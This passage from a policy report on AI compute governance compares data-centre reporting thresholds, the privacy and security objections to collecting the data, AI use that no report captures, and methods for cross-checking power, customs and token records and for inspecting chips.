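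In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this into a regular quarterly report, and expected no more than 15 companies to have anything to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized its proposal.

Later measures cover some of the same subjects. California's frontier AI law, from September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but requires developers to report on risks and serious incidents, not clusters. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and to document the compute and energy they used. Neither law requires developers to report where the chips are. For large sites in the United States, the new electricity reports may be the closest substitute, although they won't show what anyone trains there.

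These rules apply to sites of very different sizes. The table converts each threshold into H100-equivalents. For the three power thresholds, the lower number is for a site full of H100s and the higher one is for a site full of newer GB200s. For the 2023 order, the range comes from the choice of numerical precision. The row for H.R. 9183, a bill now before Congress, assumes that total power is 1.3 times IT power.

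| Rule | Threshold | Smallest site covered, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre reporting | 500 kW of IT power | 345 to 600 |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | 1 MW of IT power | 690 to 1,200 |
| H.R. 9183 (pending) | More than 50 MW in total | 26,500 to 46,000 |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | 50,000 to 100,000 |

A threshold in megawatts becomes looser as chips improve. A site just under 1 MW can hold nearly twice as much 8-bit computing power with GB200s as with H100s, and the next generation will raise the figure again. A threshold in operations per second avoids this problem, but it covers more sites every year as clusters grow.

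### Objections and replies

According to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*, operators are "loath to disclose" the electricity use of individual sites. One reason is that anyone who knows a developer's electrical power can estimate its compute, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI's figures. The standard reply to this concern is that the statistical office will publish only totals.

As with token totals, though, a large company could subtract its own figure from the total to estimate its competitor's. Suppose the data centres in one state use 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year, of which company A uses 700, company B 250 and several small firms the other 50. Company B can then work out that A used at most 750, which is only about 7% above the true figure. Many statistical offices withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure this closely,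 so the EIA would probably have to leave many regional figures blank.

Confidentiality law offers stronger protection. According to Voltgrid News, the EIA would collect the data under a 2018 statute on statistical confidentiality. The statute lets an agency use the answers only for statistics unless the company agrees otherwise, and an official who deliberately leaks them can go to prison. The EIA therefore could not pass one company's form to the officials who enforce export controls, or to a security agency looking for an undeclared cluster. This restriction helps economic statistics, because companies answer more honestly when nobody can use the answers against them. A government that also wants to find hidden clusters will need to collect data separately under a different law.

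By contrast, H.R. 9183 would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The reports would be public except for confidential commercial information. A 2024 version of the bill made reporting voluntary.

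The exception could remove much of the rule's effect if companies successfully claimed that their electricity use was a commercial secret. Enforcement would also be lenient. The agency would first ask a company that failed to report to do so, and could impose a penalty only once the report was six months late. The penalty would depend on the facility's size and the length of the delay, but the bill doesn't set an amount.

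Cost is the weakest objection to reporting, at least for energy. An operator of a 1 MW site already knows its electricity bill, and the $827 annual cost of reporting is trivial by comparison. A government that wanted to reduce the burden could survey all of the 100 largest sites and one in five of the other 1,300. This would require 360 forms and about 3,100 hours instead of 12,200, and the national total would lose little accuracy if the large sites use most of the power.

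Electricity figures for a data centre contain almost nothing personal. Privacy becomes a serious objection when the state asks cloud companies for usage by customer, since the fact that a newspaper or a defence lawyer used AI heavily in one week may be sensitive. Outside auditors could help by examining the records on the company's premises and giving the government only a checked total. But an auditor who lets the company choose the records can miss most of the important information, as METR nearly did at OpenAI.

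The security objection to collecting this data deserves more attention than it gets. A database with the address, power supply, cooling and backup generators of every large data centre would be very useful to a saboteur or a foreign intelligence service. Epoch AI and Cleanview already publish the locations and estimated power of many of the biggest sites, but a satellite image doesn't show how long the backup fuel lasts. Reuters reports that the pilots asked whether sites had backup power and what fuel it used.

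The EIA could store addresses separately from answers, delete the details once it has published the totals, and drop any question whose answer it doesn't use. Sampling would offer limited protection, because the file would omit most of the small sites but still contain the 100 that an attacker would care about most.

### Use that no report covers

Some AI use would escape even a compulsory survey that everyone answered. The table shows what three kinds of record could pick up.

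| Hidden use | Data-centre energy survey | Token reports from providers | Customs records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on private hardware | Power, if the site is above the threshold | No | Chips, if imported legally |
| Inference bought abroad | No | Only if foreign providers report | No |
| Smuggled chips | Power, but not the chips' origin | Only if a reporting provider runs them | No |
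| A company's internal use | Power | Only if the rules include it | Chips, if imported legally |
| Classified systems | Usually exempt | No | Partly |

A reporting threshold of 1 MW misses more private computing capacity than it might seem to. A site just below it can hold about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Under the same assumptions about idle time and speed as for the bookkeeper's errands, these could process around 140 billion tokens a day with an open-weight model that uses 100 billion parameters. That is enough for 1,400 attempts a day on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, at 100 million tokens each. The owner doesn't have to hide anything, because no form covers a site that small and the model's developer can't see the model running.

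Inference bought abroad, such as the inference French customers buy from Norway, leaves almost no physical trace in the buyer's country. France has one useful record, because businesses in the EU declare the value of services they buy from foreign suppliers when they account for value-added tax. The declaration doesn't separate AI from other software. Adding a line for AI services would be a modest change, but it would miss AI built into other products and wouldn't show the number of tokens.

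A smuggled chip uses as much electricity as a legal one, but its owner may well report the power use correctly while describing the machines as ordinary servers.

Internal use is the largest of these gaps in absolute terms, because research and training take up so much of a developer's compute and no customer is billed for them. Rules for token reports therefore have to specify whether a developer counts its own use, including its use of unreleased models. An energy survey at least includes the electricity consumed by internal use.

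A statistical office could reveal classified systems by accident. If it published the number of chips in the country and the number in civilian use, a reader could subtract one from the other to estimate how many the military uses. The office would have to leave military machines out of both figures, or make the total imprecise enough that the difference no longer gave a useful estimate.

### Checking one report against another

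Comparing two incomplete sources can still reveal a gap. Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and Grist gives two estimates of their electricity use. A Harvard-led study located 403 hyperscale data centres across the United States, 142 of them in Virginia, and estimated their consumption from their power capacity. By that estimate, the Virginia centres used the equivalent of 15.5% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia company sold last year.

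The percentages have different denominators, so both could be right. If Dominion sells more than about 55% of Virginia's electricity, the 28% of its sales that goes to data centres is more than 15.5% of the state's electricity. If it sells 70%, for example, its data-centre customers alone use 19.6% of the state's electricity, and the study missed at least a fifth of Virginia's data-centre use, setting aside any difference in dates. That could happen without anyone lying, because the study covered only hyperscale sites that its researchers could verify, which Grist says probably made its estimates too low.

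The same kind of check works with chips, power and tokens. Suppose a country that makes no AI chips has three records. Customs data show imports of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Operators who say their data centres run AI report a peak IT draw of 180 MW. AI providers report processing 5 trillion tokens a day. The table converts all three into H100-equivalents, assuming each draws 1.2 kW and processes 117 million tokens a day. That token rate is for a model with 100 billion active parameters under the earlier assumptions.

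| Record | Reported | H100-equivalents, central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | Imported chips | 100,000 | not estimated |
| Power | 180 MW of IT power at peak | 150,000 | 124,000 to 217,000 |
| Tokens | 5 trillion a day | 43,000 | 13,000 to 129,000 |

The power record implies 50,000 more H100-equivalents than customs recorded. The low end of the range assumes that the country uses only H100s, and the high end assumes only GB200s. Even the low end is 24,000 above the customs figure. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so would data centres including ordinary servers in their AI figure. Older chips would also explain it, because A100s need about 2.9 kW per H100-equivalent, so a country that used only A100s would have just 62,000 H100-equivalents. An official should ask which chips the sites use before accusing anyone.

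The tokens account for fewer than half of the imported chips. This gap is much weaker evidence of concealment, because training and research use chips without producing tokens for customers. The operators may also run larger models than the estimate assumes. With 300 billion active parameters, the same 5 trillion tokens would require 129,000 H100-equivalents, more than the country imported. This is another reason for providers to break down their token counts by model class and token type.

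The check works best when different people control the records. An operator with smuggled chips can make its own two reports agree by understating its power use and its tokens by the same proportion, but it can't easily change the utility's meter readings or the heat its cooling units give off. The new utility returns may therefore be more valuable for catching false reports than for the totals they provide.

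### Inspecting the chips

Once a discrepancy points to a site, inspectors have to find out what its chips are doing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters it was working on, and the owner would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched the declared record, then repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the record was genuine.

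An inspector can have a good chance of finding at least one misused chip by checking a small random sample. The formula is the same as for an attacker's chance of at least one success. If an operator uses 2,000 of its 100,000 chips for an undeclared training run, an inspector who checks 150 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. But the sample can include only chips the inspector knows about, so Shavit's method depends on a register of who owns every advanced chip. It also requires that owners can't alter the fingerprints their chips save.

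Inference is harder to check than training. A training run occupies many chips for weeks and produces a model, while a day of inference may consist of millions of unrelated requests. An auditor could rerun a sample of logged requests on the declared model and compare the answers, which would expose invented entries or a small model passed off as a large one. Because this would miss requests the operator never logged, the auditor would still need an independent figure for power or network traffic to compare with the log.

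A chip's location is easier to verify than what it is being used for. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed reply to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This check could show that chips meant for Norway had not ended up in Asia. But it is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring countries, and it doesn't work on chips that lack the feature or have no outside connection. It also wouldn't flag the chips that ByteDance has been using in Malaysia, because they are where they are supposed to be.
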